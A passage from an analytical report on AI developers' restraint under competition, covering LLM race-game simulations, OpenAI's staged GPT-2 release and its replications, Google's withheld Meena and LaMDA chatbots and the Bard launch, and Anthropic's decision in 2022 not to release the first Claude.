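Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies, in which they calculated the payoffs per round differently. If *N* companies are racing and *k* of them choose Safe, let *D* = *k* + 1.5(*N* − *k*). Each Safe company then earns 4/*D* − 1 and each Unsafe company earns 6/*D*. With three companies all choosing Unsafe, each earns about 1.33 per round. If one switches to Safe, its payoff falls to zero and the other two companies' payoffs rise to 1.5. A company that holds back alone therefore loses much more than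 each rival gains, even before the final prize is counted.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. That fits the idea that companies take more risks when they fall behind. But when the prompt described the company's executive as highly tolerant of risk, leaders chose Unsafe more often (63%) than the company in last place (50%). With no description of the executive's risk tolerance, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position. Adding competitors did not consistently make the models more or less cautious.

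A model can also make plausible moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. In another test, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and told different stories around the same rules. Changing the story shifted the share of Unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points when P meant Safe, but the differences disappeared when Q meant Safe.

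These simulations are a cheap way to find out which rules or descriptions might matter before paying people to take part. They could also reveal problems with AI agents that a company plans to use for competitive decisions. But they are weak evidence of how executives would behave, because the results depend heavily on the model and the prompt. With the same payoffs, a researcher using GPT-5-nano would conclude that developers mostly hold back, while one using the Gemini models would conclude that they mostly race.

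## GPT-2 in 2019: a withheld model that others rebuilt

Unlike forecasts and games, the GPT-2 case makes it possible to measure how long a withheld model actually stayed out of other people's hands. Several groups rebuilt it, or tried to, during 2019, and some recorded how long they took, what they spent and how good the copy was.

### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. The model could continue a few opening lines for a page or more, although users often needed several tries to get a good passage. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights), more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous language model. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper, the code for generating text and the smallest of four versions. It withheld the weights of the other three, along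 with the training code and the data.

In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It hoped to limit how many organizations would rebuild the model at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI had another motive besides fear of misuse. A senior employee described the decision as partly symbolic, according to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. The employee said staff expected that AI researchers would have to publish more carefully within about five years, and wanted to start changing habits while the idea still seemed like a joke.

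Competition also played a part. In a January 2019 blog post, Google researchers listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the possible uses of a related design, Transformer-XL. OpenAI staff took this as a sign that others would soon discuss the same capability without special caution, and they wanted to frame the discussion first. Staged release would have made little sense once a similar model was freely available.

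In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release in May, when it published the second-smallest version of the model and began sharing the two largest versions with selected partners.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version OpenAI published | Share of full size | What others had by the end of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | No known equivalent of the full model |
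| May | 355 million | 23% | A similar model specialized in news articles |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Several private copies and one public copy |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Larger models, already public |

Older accounts give the two smallest versions as 117 million and 345 million parameters, because OpenAI miscounted at first.

Rivals' progress influenced the schedule from the start. When OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version, it said that many others could already train something similar, and that the likely timing of future copies had factored into its decision. This reasoning is sound, since withholding a model protects nobody once others can easily make it, but it also means that OpenAI's restraint depended partly on what its competitors could do.

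### How long the copies took

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), a fast.ai post published the day after the announcement, estimated the cost of copying GPT-2. OpenAI's previous model had needed eight graphics chips for a month. GPT-2 was about ten times as large, so Howard assumed 80 chips for a month. Renting an eight-chip server cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000. Trial and error might double that. A group could instead buy eight chips and finish in ten months for around $20,000. Howard expected another organization to need at least a couple of months to copy the model.

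The first close equivalent to GPT-2 with a publicly known date was Grover, a family of models from the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. According to Shevlane, the team began work in April and published its paper in late May, about three and a half months after OpenAI's announcement. Grover's largest version was similar in size to the full GPT-2, but it was not an exact copy because the team trained it on news articles to study machine-written fake news.

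On 6 June, 112 days after the announcement, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, said he had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter version. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google had provided the expensive part, a week on a very large cluster of its AI chips, through a program that lends computing to researchers. Leahy planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

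Leahy's copy was poor. OpenAI helped him measure its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. On one standard test, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and Leahy's model scored 109. On two others, his scores were more than twice and more than five times as high as GPT-2's. In an addendum, he wrote that his model was probably no more dangerous as a text generator than the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already published. He thought he could easily fix the faults. Still, counting his June model as a successful replication makes GPT-2 look easier to copy than it was.

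A successful copy came in August, and anyone could download its weights. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, described how two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modeling had rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Training took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again supplied. The students had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its data, but their model's perplexity was close to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried.

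Their post mentions OpenAI's release of the 774-million-parameter model, so it cannot be earlier than August. By 29 August Cohen was discussing the copy in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The public replication lag was therefore at most 196 days, a little over six months. Howard's figure for the cost of a training run was almost exactly right, and his figure of a couple of months was a reasonable lower limit for the lag.

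Private copies came sooner. In August OpenAI said it had spoken since February with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though it did not say when each had finished or how good their models were. By then the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's largest. OpenAI acknowledged that by November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. The field thus went from having no public equivalent to having a larger model in six to nine months.

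Shevlane estimates that staged release kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months, and calls the policy a partial success. OpenAI withheld the full model for nearly nine months. For roughly the last two of those months, anyone who wanted a model of that size and quality could download the one from Brown.

### Who copied OpenAI's caution

Several groups followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that develops language software, built a chatbot demonstration on GPT-2 in May and decided not to release the large model. The Grover team held back its larger models, although researchers could get them by emailing the lead author, Rowan Zellers. AI21 Labs, a startup, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. It noted that this matched the size of the public versions of Grover and GPT-2, and it seems to have treated that size as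 a limit.

AI researchers normally published their models at once, so at least some of this caution probably would not have happened without OpenAI's. That supports the theory that a developer can lead others to match its restraint by showing it openly, and counts against the prediction that rivals of a cautious developer become less careful. The support is limited, because no one has shown that any of these groups gave up an established product or a large amount of revenue.

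The motives of the groups that stayed silent are harder to judge. More than five groups had built copies of GPT-2, and none had released a full-size one when OpenAI published its August report. OpenAI mentioned that its conversations with them touched on proprietary systems, so some may have kept quiet for business reasons.

Leahy (2019) announced on 13 June, a week after his first posts, that he had changed his mind and would not release the model, and he thanked the people who had argued with him. Tests had by then shown that the model was much less dangerous than feared. He still thought that someone could use his weights as a shortcut to a better model, and that releasing them would undermine the caution he had come to believe in.

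Gokaslan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that if two students could rebuild GPT-2, many other people could too, and that withholding it mainly deprived researchers of the best tool for detecting machine-written text. The students adapted code from Grover, whose team had withheld its largest models but published its training code. That code helped them produce the copy that ended OpenAI's head start.

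They also tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's authors with technical questions, whereas OpenAI had helped Leahy evaluate his model. Better contact might have persuaded them to wait, but they objected to the policy itself, so it might equally have changed nothing.

The case fits Polborn's assumption that the least restrained developer sets the risk for everyone. The delay would end as soon as any group that could rebuild GPT-2 published its weights. Shevlane thinks AI researchers are badly placed to coordinate on withholding models, because nearly 500 organizations had papers at one major conference in 2020, universities have little power to stop staff from publishing, and researchers build careers on papers about fashionable topics.

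### Whether anyone exploited the gap

Gokaslan and Cohen did gain recognition from OpenAI's restraint, though they gave their copy away. They rebuilt the model because OpenAI had not released it, and few people would have noticed a copy of a model that was already free.

Competitors who wanted GPT-2 itself were worse off because OpenAI withheld it. If OpenAI had published everything in February, they would have had the weights that day for free. Instead, they had to spend tens of thousands of dollars and several months, find a sponsor, or do without. In the race models, caution slows the leader and lets a rival overtake it. Withholding GPT-2 did not slow OpenAI's research, and it kept a useful product of that research from rivals. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a company will hold back at its own expense.

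Nvidia's much larger model is the closest example of a rival passing OpenAI during the delay. But OpenAI had published GPT-2's design and results in February, which gave other companies what they needed to train a bigger version. Nvidia could probably have trained its model in the same months whether or not OpenAI had released the weights.

There is also little sign that anyone made money from the gap. DeepTabNine, a tool that completes lines of computer code, came out in July, but its developers drew on GPT-2 work that was already public. Google may have won some goodwill for its chips by lending them to both Leahy and the Brown students, but its program was open to researchers in general, and neither account suggests that Google was trying to undercut OpenAI. OpenAI was not selling a GPT-2 product, so it lost no customers. It raised $1 billion from Microsoft during the episode, as VentureBeat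 reported in August. Nothing links that investment to the handling of GPT-2, but withholding the model evidently did not deter investors.

### What the delay revealed about misuse

OpenAI wanted time to find out how dangerous the model was, and its partners Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people found its writing credible. They showed people news articles written by GPT-2 and by the New York Times. In one group, 72% of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. OpenAI noted that a person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the result applies to a human working with the model rather than to the model alone.

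The Cornell researchers later had readers rate the credibility of text from three versions of the model. On a 10-point scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. More than three quarters of the total gain had come with the 774-million version, released in August. OpenAI cited the small remaining gain as a reason to release the full model. That small gain also implies that withholding the full model after August protected the public from very little.

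GPT-2's output was hard to detect reliably. In August OpenAI reported that existing detection methods had accuracy in the low to mid 90% range, and that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. By November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output.

The gap between those figures is larger than it looks. Suppose a website receives a million articles, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and its detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written articles but also flags 49,500 human ones, so 84% of the articles it flags are human-written. With 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990, reducing that share to 9%.

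The Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. Its researchers trained the model further on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and got it to produce synthetic propaganda for each. This showed that misuse was possible, but in November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases.

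That absence is hard to interpret, because critics could say that the danger had never been real, while OpenAI's defenders could say that the delay had worked. For most of the period the public had only the smaller versions, and the Brown copy had been available for little more than two months when OpenAI reported. The search could also have missed misuse, since a careful propagandist would not reveal the method, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

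### The argument over whether it was worth it

Some critics, including François Chollet, the creator of the machine learning library Keras, called the decision a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before it published the research. Shevlane argues that any laboratory in this position would face the charge, because withholding a capability only makes sense if it is new, so a warning about the risk is also a claim to have made a breakthrough. GPT-2 was largely a bigger version of an existing design, and many researchers thought OpenAI was claiming too much credit.

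Others said the policy protected nobody. VentureBeat reported that Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine learning research, argued in a live discussion on the program This Week in ML and AI that malicious groups could rebuild the model from what was already public, while students and academics with few resources would lose out. Howard argued that a government planning a disinformation campaign could easily find $100,000, but small organizations that might build defenses could not. He still saw value in a few months of warning and said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

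In the discussion with Anandkumar, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI said the lab was being cautious because it was not highly confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones. They said it was considering giving vetted researchers access, which it later did. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on broader grounds, arguing that AI research can progress sustainably only if developers consider how people might misuse what they release.

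The complaint about research was partly justified. Zellers told Shevlane that the greatest danger was not releasing such models, because researchers would have no answer ready when adversaries built their own. Cohen likewise told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. But in May OpenAI had published text generated by all four versions, with about 250,000 samples for each setting. Outside researchers could use these samples to build detectors for the full model without having access to it, but only OpenAI's partners among them could study how the model responded to further training or examine its internal workings.

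By August, some skeptics saw a use in the precedent. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had achieved little for a model so easy to copy but might suit later ones. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute, approved of the intention but questioned the fanfare. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, responded that the field would need precedents for handling risky research, and that someone had to create them if none existed. He was more rueful in 2024, after moving to Anthropic. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing such forecasts to bets by traders who foresee an event correctly but get the timing wrong.

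In August, OpenAI concluded that coordination among laboratories is "difficult, but possible". It recommended combining staged release with private sharing among partners, and published a template contract for such sharing. It planned to release the full version within a few months unless a partner's findings or signs of misuse gave it reason to wait.

OpenAI kept to its plan for a staged release. By the end of August, the Brown copy had removed most of the protective value of waiting, and OpenAI could have published at once or declared the experiment over. OpenAI said it waited until November to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. The race models predict that competition will make a developer abandon its restraint, but OpenAI held back even after much of its original reason for doing so was gone. It lost very little by waiting two more months, though, because it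 had no sales at stake and a copy was already in circulation.

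## Google's unreleased chatbots before ChatGPT

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it had no product based on the model to lose. Google had much more at stake a year later, because it had built a chatbot better than any other it tested, and such a chatbot might one day replace its search engine. Google kept successive versions from general use for three years, until OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and took the public lead. Google's motives for holding back were mixed, and caution was only one reason it fell behind.

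### Meena and LaMDA

Google announced its chatbot Meena in January 2020. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversation (*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, 2020). They asked paid raters whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second question was needed because a program that answered only "I don't know" or "ok" made sense 70% of the time. Meena averaged 79% across the two questions, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best existing chatbots.

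Neither question measured whether Meena was truthful or harmless. In the public announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) said Google was not offering a demonstration because of unsolved problems of safety and bias. They added that Google might share the trained model in the coming months to help researchers.

The team then built a successor, LaMDA, which Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented in May 2021 with two recorded conversations. In one the chatbot played the dwarf planet Pluto, and in the other a paper airplane. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA* that the largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Making the model bigger improved its conversation but did little to make it safer.

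To make LaMDA safer, the researchers had people chat with it normally, discuss sensitive topics with it, and try to provoke bad answers. Other raters marked which replies broke a list of safety rules, and the model learned to predict their ratings. LaMDA then wrote several candidate replies, dropped those with a low predicted safety score, and gave the best one left. It could also check facts with a search tool.

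These measures helped, but LaMDA still scored well below people on safety. Known sources supported only 73.2% of its replies that made factual claims. Google's blog post *LaMDA* described the work on measuring safety as "very early". Google had documented these serious flaws about ten months before ChatGPT came out.

### Who wanted a release and who refused

Meena's developers wanted to release it, even if only through a limited release like GPT-2's. According to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, Google's leadership refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. His account appears in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, the fullest history of the dispute.

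Pichai had announced Google's AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against the company's work on a military drone project. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) lists them, including commitments to avoid unfair bias and to be "appropriately cautious" in building and testing AI. The principles set no score that a chatbot must reach before release, so executives had a lot of discretion.

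The engineers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer pressed hardest for a release. De Freitas had started Meena as a side project. Shazeer, who joined later, had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. They asked Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot and tried to get it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Later they asked for a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not approve the demonstration. Pichai personally asked both men to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.

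Google came closer to a release in 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google fired after he published conversations with LaMDA and claimed it was sentient, told Fox Business that the company had considered launching a version at its May conference. He said it dropped the idea when his claims began causing controversy inside the company. Google announced the AI Test Kitchen app at that conference. From August, the app let users try LaMDA in a few structured scenarios but not in open conversation, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*.

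### Safety, reputation or advertising

After ChatGPT's success, Google's executives had to defend the policy to their staff. Entrepreneur reported that at a meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, given how long it had had LaMDA. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and had to move more conservatively, according to Newsio (2022). Pichai said Google had to be both bold and responsible. Dean's concerns also included bias, toxic language and invented facts.

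In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into praising Hitler. Nemade later named Tay and fear of bad publicity as the main obstacles to Google's releasing LaMDA, according to Kantrowitz's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*.

Search advertising was another reason to wait. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* noted that ads fit awkwardly into a conversation. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, recalled that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" of LaMDA. ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* quotes him as saying they warned that it would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine the search business. Current and former employees told Fox Business that executives also worried about search advertising, but neither they nor Suleyman describes a meeting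 at which someone rejected a release to protect that business.

All the witnesses have something to gain from their version. Shazeer and Suleyman both left to start competing companies, and Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI business. Nemade knew first-hand about the 2020 refusal but had left the project long before the 2022 decisions. Pichai has reason to present Google as careful rather than slow. The LaMDA paper is better evidence than any of their accounts because Google published it before ChatGPT existed, when no one yet needed to excuse Google's failure to release a chatbot first.

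Concern for reputation is also hard to separate from concern for safety. As in Askell and colleagues' model, a company that loses customers when its chatbot insults or misleads them has a selfish reason to prevent the harm. That reason was stronger for Google than for OpenAI, because a false answer could damage trust in Google's search engine, which billions of people used, and OpenAI had no such product.

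Google's refusals in 2020 and 2021 were restraint motivated partly by safety. The chatbots had real defects, leaders cited safety rules when they said no, and they kept refusing even when it meant losing two prominent engineers. But the harms were offensive and false answers, which Google feared largely because they would hurt the company. Executives worried mainly about the danger to users would have had less reason to change course when a competitor appeared.

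### The rush to launch Bard

ChatGPT's popularity reportedly set off a "code red" inside Google (Fortune, 2023). Google told one AI team in an internal memo to prioritize a response, according to another Fortune report (2023). The company gave the team 100 days to build a competitor. Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge, recalled the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast" (Quartz).

Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Two days after Google's announcement, Reuters spotted a mistake in an advertisement for Bard. The chatbot had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had taken one years before. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value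 that day.

Investors were reacting to a botched launch and to Microsoft's challenge, so the $100 billion loss was not simply a result of Google's having waited. A careful launch at the same time might have avoided much of it. The reaction also bears out Dean's warning about reputation. TheWrap had suggested in December that ChatGPT's errors would make the public skeptical of chatbots, and a later release therefore safer for Google, but investors, at least, had not become more forgiving.

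Bard opened to the public in March. In April, Pichai acknowledged in a television interview quoted in Fortune (2023) that nobody had yet solved the problem of models making things up, which was one of the main reasons Dean had given for holding back four months earlier. Google had given up its restraint because of a competitor even though an original reason for it still applied, as the race models predict.

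A more charitable reading is that once millions of people were using ChatGPT, withholding a similar chatbot protected few of them from false answers. OpenAI had reasoned the same way about GPT-2 when others learned to copy it. Google told Fox Business that it often reassesses the conditions for a release, and that because of the excitement it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. This reasoning could justify launching Bard earlier, but not rushing the launch.

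Google would probably have released something eventually even without ChatGPT, although Nemade believes it would have withheld the technology if OpenAI had not put pressure on it. AI Test Kitchen was already under way, and Elizabeth Reid, then Google's vice president of search, told Fox Business that the company had been demonstrating search products with AI-written answers internally since early 2022. ChatGPT brought the release forward, but nobody can say by how much.

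### Whether OpenAI used the gap

OpenAI knew about Google's chatbots. Adiwardana and Luong thanked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, for comments on a draft of the Meena paper. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, discussed Google's decision to withhold Meena in his newsletter and compared it with OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 (Clark 2020). LaMDA was public knowledge from May 2021.

There is little evidence that OpenAI launched ChatGPT because Google was holding back. The launch was so quiet that the investor Elad Gil, speaking with Pichai on the podcast Cheeky Pint, called it "a little bit of a buried launch". In December 2022 Altman was publicly warning people not to rely on ChatGPT for anything important. If OpenAI had spotted an opening in Google's main market, it would probably have promoted ChatGPT more. In timing the launch, OpenAI seems to have worried more about a chatbot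 from Anthropic than about Google.

OpenAI still gained from the lack of a public Google chatbot. ChatGPT amazed people partly because most of them had never been able to talk freely with anything like it. If Google had opened LaMDA to everyone in May 2022, some of ChatGPT's first users would already have had a Google chatbot, and ChatGPT would have seemed less new. The extra attention and users count as exploitation even if OpenAI did not plan it, though the size of the gain is unknown. LaMDA might equally have behaved badly and been withdrawn, as Microsoft's Tay was, leaving OpenAI without a Google rival anyway.

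Google withheld its chatbots, but it had already published research that competitors needed to build theirs. OpenAI based its GPT models on the transformer design, which Google published in 2017.

The clearest gains from Google's restraint went to people who left the company. De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues they were frustrated that they could not release their chatbot to the public, and their new company, Character, released one in 2022. Suleyman, who said he was also frustrated that LaMDA could not launch, left to co-found Inflection AI, which raised $1.5 billion and built a cluster of 22,000 advanced chips. In the race models, the set of competitors is fixed, but Google's restraint created new competitors, staffed by people who had worked on the chatbots it was holding back.

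### How long the loss lasted

Google needed a little over two years to catch up. Pichai told Cheeky Pint that Google had been behind in frontier language models, and that outsiders probably recognized its recovery with Gemini 2.5, released in March 2025. (Google had by then renamed Bard as Gemini, after the models that powered it.) Quartz reported in March that Gemini models ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of competing models.

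Analysts praised Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, and in early December OpenAI declared its own "code red" to improve ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026 Pichai said that two or three laboratories at the frontier were pushing one another hard and that any lead was likely to change within months.

Google was slower to catch up in users than in technology. It reported 400 million monthly users of the Gemini app in May 2025, 650 million in October 2025 and more than 750 million in February 2026. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. A monthly count includes people who open an app only once that month, so ChatGPT was still well ahead that autumn. This gap in users is the part of Google's loss that best fits the prediction of lasting damage.

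The company as a whole soon recovered. Alphabet was worth over $1.2 trillion in December 2022 and about $4 trillion three years later, though much of that gain had nothing to do with chatbots. Google had the resources to catch up, including AI chips of its own design, huge data centers and the profits of its search business. Pichai put its annual capital spending at about $180 billion in 2026, up from $30 billion. A startup that fell two years behind would have had none of these advantages, so Google's recovery is weak evidence about whether a smaller developer could survive the same delay.

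Restraint probably did not cause the whole two-year lag, either. In Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025), Google's co-founder said the company had been "too scared" to bring chatbots to people because they "say dumb things". In the same answer, he also said that Google had not taken the transformer seriously enough and had failed to invest in the computing power to scale it up. Withholding a chatbot does not prevent a company from training larger ones, as Google did when it went from Meena to LaMDA. Underinvestment was a separate mistake that would have set Google back even if it had released LaMDA.

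In December 2025 Altman said that Google could have smashed OpenAI if it had taken OpenAI seriously in 2023, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025). This suggests that Google could still have recovered after 2022, though Altman may have been exaggerating to make OpenAI's survival look more impressive. If he was right, some of Google's losses came from its weak response after its restraint had ended.

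Google won Shazeer back for a time through a $2.7 billion deal with Character, and he became a leader of the Gemini project. In June 2026 he left again, this time for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026). Google had been releasing chatbots for three years by then, so the policy of withholding them, which drove him out the first time, is unlikely to explain his second departure.

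### What Google's leaders concluded

Brin has been the more self-critical of the two. In September 2024 he said Google had been "too timid to deploy" language models (Benzinga, *Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Admits Company Was 'Too Timid'*), and he repeated the point at Stanford in December 2025.

In April 2026, Pichai defended the delay. He said that the version of LaMDA he had seen was "a lot more toxic" and that Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". He explained that Google did not have a version fully trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly. His account is compatible with the LaMDA paper, which describes a safety system that worked largely by discarding bad replies after the model had written them. Such a filter can miss some bad replies.

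The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) presented Pichai's remarks as an account of Google putting safety before speed, but in the interview he also gave other explanations. He said that years of running a search engine had given Google a higher bar for quality, and that it may have missed a signal that OpenAI got from computer programming, where the improvement from one model to the next was easier to see. He also compared ChatGPT to YouTube, which surprised Google when it had its own video service. On this view, some small competitor will always surprise a large internet company with a new product, and the large company should expect to catch up rather than be first every time.

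Google's practice moved toward Brin's view. In March 2024 he said that Gemini 1.5 Pro had begun as part of a scaling experiment, and that Google let people try it because, when the team saw what it could do, "we don't want to wait" (*Sergey Brin on Gemini 1.5 Pro (Goldfish)*). At the same event he said Google had "definitely messed up" with Gemini's image generator, which had just caused an outcry by producing historically inaccurate pictures of people. He blamed mostly a lack of thorough testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*).

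One failure doesn't prove that Google had lowered all its standards, and LaMDA might have embarrassed the company just as badly even after years of review. Google also continued to hold some things back. It kept its early image generators from the public in 2022, and in 2026 Pichai still cited security and the consequences of mistakes as reasons why AI agents were spreading slowly within the company. But the executives who had once refused even a limited demonstration of Meena were now willing to release an experimental model and learn about some of its faults from users.

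## Anthropic's unreleased Claude in 2022

Like Google, Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot when ChatGPT came out. Then a startup of about 50 people, it had trained the first version of Claude earlier in 2022 and decided not to offer it to the public. Anthropic says it feared starting a race, whereas Google had worried mostly about bad answers. People familiar with OpenAI have also described how that company reacted to news of Anthropic's project. Most episodes of restraint lack this kind of evidence.

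### What Anthropic has said about the decision

The earliest account is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. It said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It had since begun deploying Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller".

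That passage does not mention an arms race. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic warned that rapid progress could trigger competitive races and lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems, but it did not give this as its reason for withholding Claude.

Later accounts give the risk of a race as the main reason Anthropic didn't release Claude. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, describes staff debating a release on the messaging service Slack in summer 2022. Some feared that a successful Claude would push other laboratories to rush out their own chatbots and spend less time testing later ones. Amodei shared enough of this fear to hold Claude back. Two years later, he told Time magazine, "I suspect it was the right thing to do."

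Amodei was more definite in February 2026, when he told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath, according to NDTV, that Anthropic had not released Claude because it worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. He said Anthropic felt free to release its model once another company had started the race, and that "probably the world gained a few months".

The dates are compatible if Anthropic trained the model in spring and debated it in summer. The length of the restraint depends on which date is used. Counting from the summer debate, Anthropic waited roughly three to six months before ChatGPT appeared, and another three and a half months before it formally introduced Claude in March 2023.

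The change in the stated reason is harder to assess. Amodei may have given a fuller account of his thinking in 2022, or he may best remember the fear that came true. Nobody has published the internal messages that could settle the question, and nearly all the evidence about Anthropic's motives comes from Anthropic. Sources familiar with OpenAI confirm that word of an Anthropic chatbot was circulating before ChatGPT's release, but they cannot say why Anthropic had kept it private.

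Anthropic could also wait fairly easily that summer because it had raised $580 million in April 2022 and did not urgently need customers. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the funding round.

### Testing the argument for waiting

Amodei's argument depends on the assumptions that releasing a powerful chatbot would make other companies hurry, that waiting would leave more time for safety work, and that this time was worth the lost business.

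The response to ChatGPT's release is strong evidence that a chatbot could start a race. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, and Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*. Google rushed out Bard, and Chinese technology companies hurried to build their own chatbots.

It is much less clear whether Claude would have had the same effect. BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta released a few months before ChatGPT, flopped, and Meta withdrew another language model, Galactica, after three days. Some OpenAI employees expected ChatGPT to bore people because it used an old model. Few people outside the industry had heard of Anthropic, so a public Claude might also have gone largely unnoticed, in which case withholding it delayed nothing.

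Anthropic also could not control when a rival would release a chatbot. Amodei told Kamath that "a couple of other companies" could see how powerful the models were. Google was holding back LaMDA, but OpenAI was already planning to release chatbots in early 2023. As with GPT-2, the first developer to release would end the delay, so Anthropic could not have expected to gain more than several months.

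Anthropic used some of the time before Claude's release for research. In its 2023 statement, it argued that some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles. Researchers developing such methods needed a model like Claude.

Anthropic could have studied Claude while selling it. Withholding it could, however, have eased the pressure on other developers to cut their testing short for a time. OpenAI spent part of autumn 2022 testing GPT-4, but no one has shown that it would have tested less if Claude had been public, or that the extra months made any later system safer. Waiting also meant that Anthropic learned less from users, and learning from users was one of OpenAI's reasons for launching ChatGPT.

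### Did news of Claude hurry ChatGPT?

If several reports are right, Claude helped start the AI race before it was released. The earliest detailed report of how OpenAI timed ChatGPT is Kevin Roose's New York Times column of 3 February 2023, which Picciano (2023) reproduces in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* Roose reported that in mid-November 2022, an OpenAI executive surprised staff by telling them to release a chatbot within two weeks. They had spent the year working toward GPT-4, which the company planned to launch in early 2023 along with a few chatbots.

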